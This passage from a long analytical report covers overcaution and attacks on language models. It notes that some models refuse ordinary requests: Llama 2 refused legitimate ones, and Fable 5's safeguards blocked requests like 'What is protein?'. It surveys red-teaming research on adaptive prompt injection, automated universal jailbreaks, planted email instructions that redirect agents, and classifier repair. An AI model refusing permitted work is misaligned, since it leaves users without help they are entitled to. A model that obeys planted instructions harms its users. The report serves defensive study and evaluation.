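Defenders have one clear advantage in that they can search their own code before anyone else has a reason to. A company can run a model on unreleased software, and any flaw it fixes then never needs a public patch. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, reported completing a year's worth of penetration testing, or simulated attacks, in under three weeks with the latest models. The single minor vulnerability in curl also fits this view, since a project that has already searched its code thoroughly may have few easy flaws left.

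VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws weakly supports the defenders' case. VulnCheck lists 442 catalogue entries that credit Anthropic with finding the flaw, and attackers are known to have exploited two of them. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, the expected number would be about six. But the counts are small, and attackers have had less time to exploit recently published flaws.

Attackers, by contrast, need only one unpatched machine. If an organisation has 500 machines and each has a 1% chance of being unpatched, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is unpatched is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. An attacker can also pay for an exploit once and use it against every organisation that runs the same software. Many criminals who could never have built one of the Windows exploits could afford to buy one at $2,000.

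Faster searching by defenders can help attackers for a while, because each published fix gives attackers another lead. In the Windows test, Mythos Preview's attempts to build full exploits cost about $750 per patch, including failures. At that rate, trying 1,400 patches would cost about $1 million, which a government or a large criminal group could afford. The number of exploits this would produce is unknown, because many of Microsoft's October fixes were probably for other kinds of flaws.

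Which advantage matters more depends on how users get their updates. A browser that updates itself every week gives attackers little time, and its developers can publish many fixes. Xiao and colleagues expect the worst effects on industrial control systems, medical devices and household gadgets, which may wait months for a maintenance slot or never receive a patch. For vendors in general, they suggest that reducing the number of flaws would be a more durable solution than patching faster. Vendors could start by rewriting critical parts in programming languages that prevent memory errors, or by adding hardening that blocks whole classes of exploit.

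## Automated attackers against defended models

Like some patches in the 2016 final, many published defences for language models fail once attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such defences with adaptive attacks and achieved a success rate above 90% against most. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

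The difference arose because most of the original papers had used fixed lists of known attacks, or general attack programs that weren't adapted to the defence being tested.

### Published defences under adaptive attack

The 12 defences worked in four ways. Some added instructions to the model's input, some trained the model on examples of attacks, some put a filter in front of it, and some relied on a check that attackers weren't supposed to know about. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, in case any had only fooled the automatic scoring.

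Many of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent reads material that an attacker has altered. An automated search made up to 800 tries at each scenario. The success rates in the table are the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded, and an adaptive attack counts as successful if at least one try worked.

| Model | Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median tries to first success |
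|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | MELON | 66% | 0% | 71% | 110 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% | 82 |

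Spotlighting uses markers to show the model which text to trust. MELON runs the agent twice and looks for suspicious actions that appear in both runs. PIGuard is a filter.

With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack, but the adaptive search succeeded against it in three-quarters of the scenarios. A zero success rate for fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who adapts. Of the three defences, PIGuard protected Gemini best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

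These tests favoured the attacker in some respects. The researchers wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they didn't limit the attacker's resources. Against filters, the search had access to the filter's confidence scores, which an outsider usually can't see. Information about how a defence worked also helped. With Llama 3.3 70B as the target, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without that information and in 95% with it.

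Nasr and colleagues also left out one promising type of defence, in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Hidden instructions can't change a plan that already exists, so the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. But this defence only works for tasks the agent can plan without reading the untrusted material, which excludes tasks such as doing whatever an email asks.

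### Many attempts at a low success rate

A single attack on a newer model rarely succeeds, even when it comes from a skilled person. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, the estimates for chemical weapons were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, they were 2.9% and 6.2%.

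If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises quickly with the number of attempts, even at these low rates. The table calculates that chance with the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, using three values of *p*: the two chemical weapons figures and 0.3%, the rate for the hardest model to break in Gray Swan's latest public contest.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
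|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs roughly 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. That is about 50 attempts at a success rate of 5.7% and 1,000 at 0.3%. Cutting the success rate to a tenth therefore requires the attacker to make ten times as many attempts. That may stop a person typing by hand, but a program can easily make a thousand attempts unless the developer notices and closes the account.

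But real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. VentureBeat cites Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's published account of how it tested the model. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

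If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% after only eight attempts, and failure after 200 would have been practically impossible. Instead, the defence still held in about a fifth of cases. The two 200-attempt figures match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, so the test may have covered very few scenarios.

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose two models each fail against 1% of attempts. The first fails 1% of the time in every scenario. The second fails 10% of the time in one scenario in ten and never in the rest. After 100 attempts at each scenario, an attacker will probably have broken the first model in about 63% of scenarios but the second in only 10%, even though the success rate per attempt is the same.

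Success was similarly uneven among attackers in Gray Swan's contest of 16 to 27 November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent the models 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model. At that rate, anyone who sent 100 independent messages would have had a 94% chance of at least one break, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. Yet only 1,179 people, or 26%, broke a model. Many of the others may have given up early, but those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each. A minority probably found approaches that worked and used them repeatedly.

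Research reported by Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that a large collection of successful automated attacks may also contain the same attack thousands of times. The number of successes can therefore greatly exceed the number of separate weaknesses.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may learn from a failed attempt how to improve the next one. Cisco tested 15 closed models with single messages and with longer conversations. In longer conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Part of that rise could come from the attacker having more chances within a conversation. For the three Amazon Nova models, longer conversations worked less well than single messages.

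#### Where the attack enters

How well a model resists attack can depend heavily on how it is used. Opus 4.6 failed often when operating a graphical interface, but it withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 results for GPT-6 Sol, which show a similar contrast. The model resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in material that an agent reads. It therefore failed almost 300 times as often against indirect injections, the kind of attack that matters most for agents.

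Resistance to prompt injection seems to be improving. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised Anthropic's system card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts per scenario. These rates are probably shares of attempts, since a rate of 0.41% of scenarios would require more than 240 scenarios. If the attempts were independent, an attacker making 200 of them would succeed at least once 56% of the time against Mythos 5 and 98% of the time against Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.6 results suggest the true chances are lower.

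Comparing system cards over time is risky because the tests change as well as the models. Opus 4.6 scored zero on coding in February and the later Opus 4.8 scored 2.09%, but the increase could simply mean that Anthropic's attacks had become stronger.

### When attackers and targets both improve

Better models should make better attackers, but they may also be better at recognising an attack. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both effects in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, after removing the attackers' safety training so that they wouldn't refuse to take part. In each pair, the attacker tried to make the target comply with 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, using four attack methods that imitate human red-teamers. The attacker had up to 25 attempts at each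 request, and a separate model judged whether any had worked.

Stronger models were better attackers. Success rates also fell as the target became more capable, and they fell sharply once it was more capable than the attacker. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If the attacker's score is *a* and the target's is *t*, both written as fractions, the capability gap is

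gap = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − ln(*t*/(1 − *t*)).

The gap is zero when the scores are equal and positive when the attacker's is higher. Across most of the targets, the typical relationship between the gap and the success rate *s* was

ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. The first three rows below give the formula's predictions for that attacker, and the last row is for a stronger one.

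| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 80% | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |

This formula depends only on the gap between attacker and target, so neither side gains if both improve equally. But a deployed model that stays the same becomes less safe as attackers improve. Attacks on the target that scores 80% would go from succeeding on 9% of requests to succeeding on 31%. That prediction goes beyond the data, since no attacker in the study scored as high as it assumes. It still supports the recommendation by Panfilov and colleagues that developers retest existing systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

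Four early Llama models were much harder to break than the curve predicted from their exam scores, probably because of their safety training. Llama 2 models are known for refusing legitimate requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained on attacks. So a developer can make a model safer than its general ability would suggest, though this sometimes makes it less useful.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much weaker link between capability and safety. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attacks that people had devised in a public contest. Exam scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them.

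The more recent *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), from the network security company F5, show a similar pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a security score of 97.40 and Claude Fable 5 has 98.01, although Fable 5's average performance is more than twice as high.

The two findings are compatible. Panfilov and colleagues varied the attacker as well as the target and gave every target the same safety instructions, which made the effect of capability easier to see. AISI compared finished products from companies that had invested very different amounts in defence. Capability may well help a defender, all else being equal, but differences in defensive effort appear to matter more among finished products.

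### Guarded and unguarded subjects

AISI also measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on a wide range of harmful requests. It compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first model to answer biological misuse requests, using an attack that was already public. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new attack.

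The increase was limited to subjects that developers had chosen to guard. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said his team needed about five hours to break a single model's safeguards on biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. One company's latest model took about 30 minutes to break, while another's took about five hours.

Biological misuse may be easier to guard against because few legitimate users ask for the same information. AISI notes that this makes it possible to block harmful requests without refusing many useful ones. Cybersecurity is harder because defenders need much of the same help as attackers. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 on cyber-related coding requests, the model refused malicious ones much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial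 Analysis, 2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing malicious requests and helping with legitimate ones.

In 2026, experts could still jailbreak defended models for cyber misuse within hours. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. According to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

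These times give no sign that effort has kept rising at the rate AISI saw in 2025, but they don't show that it has levelled off, because they concern a different subject and AISI's methods have improved. Davies said his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress.

#### The price of an automated jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates the cost of automated attacks in dollars. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic parts, and a program recombined them into new attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

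| Model | Estimated cost to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5, the cost in cybersecurity alone was $24. The figures cover only the cost of searching with FAR.AI's tools, so an attacker would first have to build similar ones.

The full technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes tests of 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random tries doesn't rule one out. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, that many tries would still have about a 5% chance of missing them all. The $14,000 is therefore a statistical lower bound, and the true cost could be far higher.

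Some models have hardly any protection. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every dangerous subject tested. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. If a well-defended model refuses, an attacker can therefore turn to a poorly defended one, as long as it is capable enough for the task.

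#### What counts as a success

A jailbroken model can comply with a request without producing anything dangerous. AISI warns that its figures measure whether a model complied, and that the answer could be wrong or too technical for a novice to use. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher shared apparent jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from other models and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but its objection about public information applies to any test that counts only compliance.

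The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks in much the same way as software flaws. The grade would depend on how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Until testers share such a scale, one evaluator's success rate may not be comparable with another's.

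#### Whether attack scales better

There is some direct evidence that attackers gain more than defenders from extra computing power. Panfilov and colleagues cite a study by Howe and colleagues that found this when defenders used the power to train models against attacks. Panfilov and colleagues also cite work showing that defenders gain when a model uses more computing power to reason before it answers, so the result may depend on how defenders use the power.

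AISI's measurements are harder to reconcile with a general advantage for attackers. The safeguards on one subject became about 40 times harder to break over six months, even though attackers' tools were also improving. FAR.AI's prices differ more than 200-fold between models available at the same time, which suggests that a developer's choices can outweigh substantial progress by attackers.

But even 40 times a small cost can be affordable. If an expert charged $200 an hour, a jailbreak that took seven hours would cost $1,400, and the attacker could reuse it until the developer found and blocked it. So the evidence supports the narrower claim that attack scales better against models and subjects where the defender has stopped investing. Where developers do invest, they have made attacks much more expensive but not impossible.

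### People against automated attackers

In 2025, people as a group were still better than machines at finding prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and compared the results with their automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison favoured the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search had only one run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, but the search beat the other two. The researchers expect several independent runs would have improved the search's result considerably. They also caution that people didn't put equal effort into every scenario.

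Most individual attempts in the contest failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with one of the defences, for example, only 0.2–0.3% of submissions worked. The human advantage came from a few skilled people and the variety of a large crowd, not from the average participant.

A skilled individual can still find weaknesses that a standard test misses. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in which an outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried an attack of his own, which succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time, though on a small sample. If the firm's 720 runs had been independent samples of everything an attacker might try, they would have implied a true success rate below about 0.4%, but Rehberger's attack was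 evidently unlike any of the firm's scenarios.

The results for GPT-5.6 also suggest that experts have an advantage. AISI's red team found universal cyber jailbreaks within hours, while FAR.AI's random search found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, AISI tested pre-launch versions, and OpenAI fixed the attacks AISI reported. FAR.AI's search was also deliberately simple, and with expert guidance it found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models.

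More advanced automation has already narrowed the gap. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses for the most dangerous subjects. The method also got past GPT-5's input filter without starting from a human-written attack.

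Experts had to design that program, so it doesn't show that a machine can match them at inventing new kinds of attack. But the program does weaken the forecast by Panfilov and colleagues that human red-teaming will become less effective as models improve. They treated a human attacker as a fixed opponent with an exam score of 89.8%. Their formula gives this attacker a 31% success rate against an equally capable model and 11% against one that scores 95%. But people can build better tools, and the researchers acknowledge that their four attack methods don't cover everything a human red-teamer might try.

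## Automated repair of model defences

Developers can automate repair as well as attack. Once they know of a working jailbreak, they can have a language model write many similar ones, train a filter on them and deploy it to every user. Training the filter can take about 45 minutes, the average time the 2025 finalists needed to submit a software patch. Finding the attack, checking the fix and deploying it usually take longer.

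### From a reported attack to a deployed fix

The most detailed published timings come from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the company's defences against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Step | Time | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the attack | Unpredictable | The finder keeps it secret or sells it |
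| Generate similar examples and train a new classifier | 30–40 minutes | The examples are too much like the original |
| Test on attacks and ordinary requests | 1–2 hours | The tests include only familiar attacks |
| Deploy | Sometimes days | The software around the classifier fails |
| All steps, if adjusting a classifier is enough | Often 1–10 days | |
| All steps, if the attack calls for a new kind of defence | Weeks to months | |

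To learn of attacks early, Anthropic pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. It also runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations and hires firms to watch forums and black markets. In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past an early set of classifiers on the first question, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed an average of about 50 hours. At that pace, the top reward works out to about $520 an hour, and anyone who offers more could keep Anthropic from getting the jailbreak.

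Looking for attacks also reduces users' privacy. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and requests it had wrongly blocked.

To test the retraining step, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise and split them by date. It trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier half, and the success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is a fairer test than reusing the same attacks, but the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones because both came from one exercise. After retraining, the classifier also wrongly flagged more harmless questions, with false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

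A good classifier can still fail in deployment. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an apparent universal jailbreak that was actually a software error. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but the system still sent up to 128 more tokens.

Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If a new public jailbreak appears every *T* days and each repair takes *R* days, the model is open to attack for about *R*/*T* of the time. Anthropic could therefore meet the one-in-ten target with one-day repairs if a new jailbreak appeared every ten days, but if repairs took ten days, jailbreaks would have to be at least 100 days apart.

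### Learning from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the method of training on imitations in *Rapid Response*. They argued that developers should put more effort into noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly, because attackers had broken some of the best defences within hours of release.

One test of automated repair used three language models and six jailbreaking strategies. The defender saw one successful example of each strategy, and another model wrote 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers then trained an input filter on the imitations and on ordinary conversations. Attacks that used the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often on average, and modified versions that the filter hadn't seen succeeded 93.6% less often.

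Training the filter on the full set of imitations, rather than on the single examples alone, cut the average attack success rate from 12% to about 1.3%.

Peng and colleagues also tried having a model write text patterns and a program block any text that matched them. Like the label-printer patch that rejects only one name, the patterns worked much less well against modified attacks, though they worked well against more of the same ones.

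The results probably overstate how well the method would work against determined attackers. The modified attacks were variations on strategies the filter already covered, and an attacker who understood the repair method might find a way around it. The test of over-refusal was also easy, because it drew on the same collection of ordinary conversations as the training data.

Relying on rapid repair also means assuming that the first few successful attacks do little harm. That may be reasonable for weapons development, where Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It is a poor assumption for prompt injection, because an agent can forward a private email in a single action.

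### Blocking an attack and removing the weakness

A developer who retrains a filter on a jailbreak has no specific missing check to add, like the length check in the label printer, and can only hope that the filter generalises from the examples. Sometimes, though, attacks reveal a design flaw in the defence that the developer can remove.

Anthropic's original classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues describe, start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to generate examples for training two classifiers, one to check users' inputs and another to check the protected model's answers as it writes them. Developers can cover a new danger by rewriting the list and generating new examples.

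In the first trial, 405 invited participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to jailbreak an early prototype, and nobody got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be practical. An improved version refused over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

In this design, the output classifier received an answer without the question that prompted it, so attackers could get the model to disguise its answer to look harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore introduced a classifier that takes the question and answer together. It cost 50% more to run, so they looked for ways to make it cheaper.

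Their final system first checks every conversation with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity, and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to a full classifier. For one open model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

| System | Serious breaks / attempts | Breaks per million attempts | Computing cost relative to original design | Ordinary traffic refused |
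|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 / 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 2 / 226,000 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, full one if needed | 5 / 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, full classifier if needed | 1 / 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

A serious break here is an attack that got harmful detail on more than five of eight forbidden questions. The fall in cost is clear, but the fall in breaks is less certain because there were so few. At the original rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaks on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The rewards and questions also changed between some of the tests.

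Attackers could adapt to each new design, so these results are better evidence than a rerun of old attacks would be. But experts outside the reward programme used automated tools and a great deal of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the third system. A month later, the automated attack by Davies and colleagues also got past Anthropic's classifiers.

#### Training Gemini to ignore planted instructions

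Google DeepMind tried to repair the model itself. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that outside filters leave the underlying problem in place, because the model still confuses instructions it should follow with material it should only read.

Google DeepMind built conversations in which Gemini used tools such as email, and had automated attackers plant instructions that made Gemini leak private data. For each successful attack, the team generated a response in which the model ignored the planted instructions and did what the user had asked. The team then trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples.

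The success rate of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18% on 1,799 prompts containing them, which seemed a great improvement. The researchers then reran their attack programs against the new model. The table gives the share of test cases in which each program's best attack succeeded.

| Attack program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
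|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Training lowered the success rates of attacks on Gemini by an average of 47 percentage points. It almost eliminated the Beam Search attacks, which look for strings of random-looking tokens. TAP and Actor Critic write attacks in ordinary language, and TAP still succeeded nearly every time with the calendar. The training examples had included the email tool but not the calendar. Gemini had apparently learned to resist some kinds of attack without learning a general rule about which text to obey.

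Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater ability partly offset the benefit of the training. They had sometimes found that earlier versions that followed instructions better were also easier to attack.

The training did not obviously make the model less useful, since Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public ranking. Adding a second defence, a warning after the untrusted text telling the model not to reveal private information, lowered TAP's success rate with the calendar to 6.2%. The same warning had left the rate at 10.8% on the older model, which lacked this training, so most of the protection came from the warning. However, users sometimes want an agent to share private information, and the researchers think the warning may work less well against more complicated attacks.

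Shi and colleagues also recommend combining trained models with systems such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted component. This doesn't remove the model's confusion, but it can keep that confusion from causing a harmful action.

### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attempt to find attacks before outsiders do, so that the defender isn't always behind. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user.

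OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent, rewarding the model for successful attacks. Before settling on an attack, the model can test it in a simulator, see the agent's full reasoning and actions, then revise the attack and try again. In one example, the attacking model planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

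The attacking model found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against them, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the update to all Atlas users. The company published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer it made the agent. OpenAI expects that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

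The attacking model can also keep learning alongside the defender, as in OpenAI's later GPT-Red. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compares this joint training with training only one side. A defender trained alone quickly became almost perfect against a fixed set of attacks but did poorly on other safety tests. When the attacker was also improving, the defender learned more slowly but ended up more robust.

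When only the attacker was trained, it kept succeeding against the fixed defender, but its rewritten requests often no longer asked for the original harmful thing. This resembles the risk of training an attacker with a lenient judge.

Joint training can also produce a model that refuses too much. In the same experiments, one version of Llama 3.1 complied with only about 53% of legitimate requests after training. Compliance rose to about 94% when the models could reason in hidden text before answering. The effect differed between families of models, so this remedy may not work for every model.

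### What ordinary users lose

The 2016 finalists had to take a service offline to patch it, but a developer can usually patch a hosted model while it keeps running. Users may still lose availability through refusals, slower or more expensive answers, and delays in getting access to a model.

Extra computing is now the smallest of these losses, at least for narrow filters. Sharma and colleagues measured a 23.7% increase in the computing needed to run the model. If the original design in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison added the same amount, their final system would add less than 1%.

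Refusals have fallen too, by about a third on a like-for-like basis. In their own comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%, against 0.073% for the older design. They also contrast their 0.05% with the extra 0.38% that Sharma's team reported, which makes the reduction look larger.

Even if a filter blocks only 0.05% of requests, most of those it blocks can be legitimate. It would block 50 requests in 100,000. If only one of the 100,000 came from an attacker, at least 49 of the 50 blocked requests would be legitimate.

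#### The Fable 5 case

Broader filters affect many more people. Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A filter that blocked 0.05% of requests at random would affect 5% of sessions only if each session contained about 100 requests.

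Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model the day after launch, though it soon got a normal answer. The safeguards also affected some defenders. According to SC Media, the security veteran Matt Suiche found that even a request to "write secure code" triggered them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers struggled to evaluate the model because it refused some of their questions or passed them to the weaker model.

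Anthropic had chosen this deliberately. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block anyway. A wider margin makes a small classifier error less likely to let through something dangerous, but more legitimate users lose access.

Three days after the model launched, the US government restricted foreign access to it because Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, says the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The severity of the jailbreak remained in dispute, and Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws.

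Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the model returned on 1 July. Users had been without it for 19 days, mostly because of the government's order. The repair also made the classifiers flag more harmless coding requests. An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

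Reducing over-refusal took longer than blocking the jailbreak. On 7 August, 59 days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that biology requests would fall back to the weaker model about 85% less often. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution with expert advice, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. They also had to check that it still caught dangerous requests. Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

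Kelly, writing for a software vendor, quotes Anthropic's September estimate that the cybersecurity safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, would interrupt coding sessions about 60% less often. But Anthropic says they still trigger more often than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. If more capable models need wider safety margins, developers may have to keep repeating this work.

### Whether automation favours the defender

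The Atlas project shows several advantages a developer has over outside attackers. OpenAI can show its own attacking model the agent's full reasoning, which it hides from the public, and can spend far more on computing than most attackers. Anthropic's probes likewise depend on access to the model's internal activity.

A company that hosts its model can replace it for everyone at once, without waiting for users to install a patch and without publishing code that reveals what it fixed. Developers lose this advantage with models that people have downloaded, because they can't recall the copies.

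These advantages help most if an update also stops attacks that the developer hasn't seen, but the evidence for that is weaker. Google used the same three attack programs in training and testing, and one of them still succeeded almost every time with an unfamiliar tool. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how much protection the training gives against unknown methods. An automated attacker such as OpenAI's can produce new attacks indefinitely, but a defender trained against it may still be vulnerable to people who think of different ones.

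Outside experts can also break a defence faster than developers typically repair it. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Adjusting a classifier often takes one to ten days. The institute reports what it finds, so its speed helps the defender. A criminal with the same skill would keep the method secret, and Anthropic couldn't begin the repair until it noticed the attack.

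The strongest evidence for defenders is that Anthropic's redesigned classifiers did at least as well against new human attackers at a fraction of the cost. The improvement came from changing what information the classifiers received, which took months of research. Faster retraining alone wouldn't have achieved it. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks also allows a higher severity rating for a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability of the model and would take a long time to patch.

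## Tournaments between automated attackers and defended models

Most tests of model defences keep one side fixed. Researchers attack a published defence, or a developer retrains a model on attacks the developer already has. A few contests have instead set teams of attackers against teams of defenders, as DARPA did in 2016. The Amazon Nova AI Challenge of 2025 is the closest match. Five university teams built programs to attack AI coding assistants, and five others built assistants to withstand the attacks.

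### The rules of the Nova challenge

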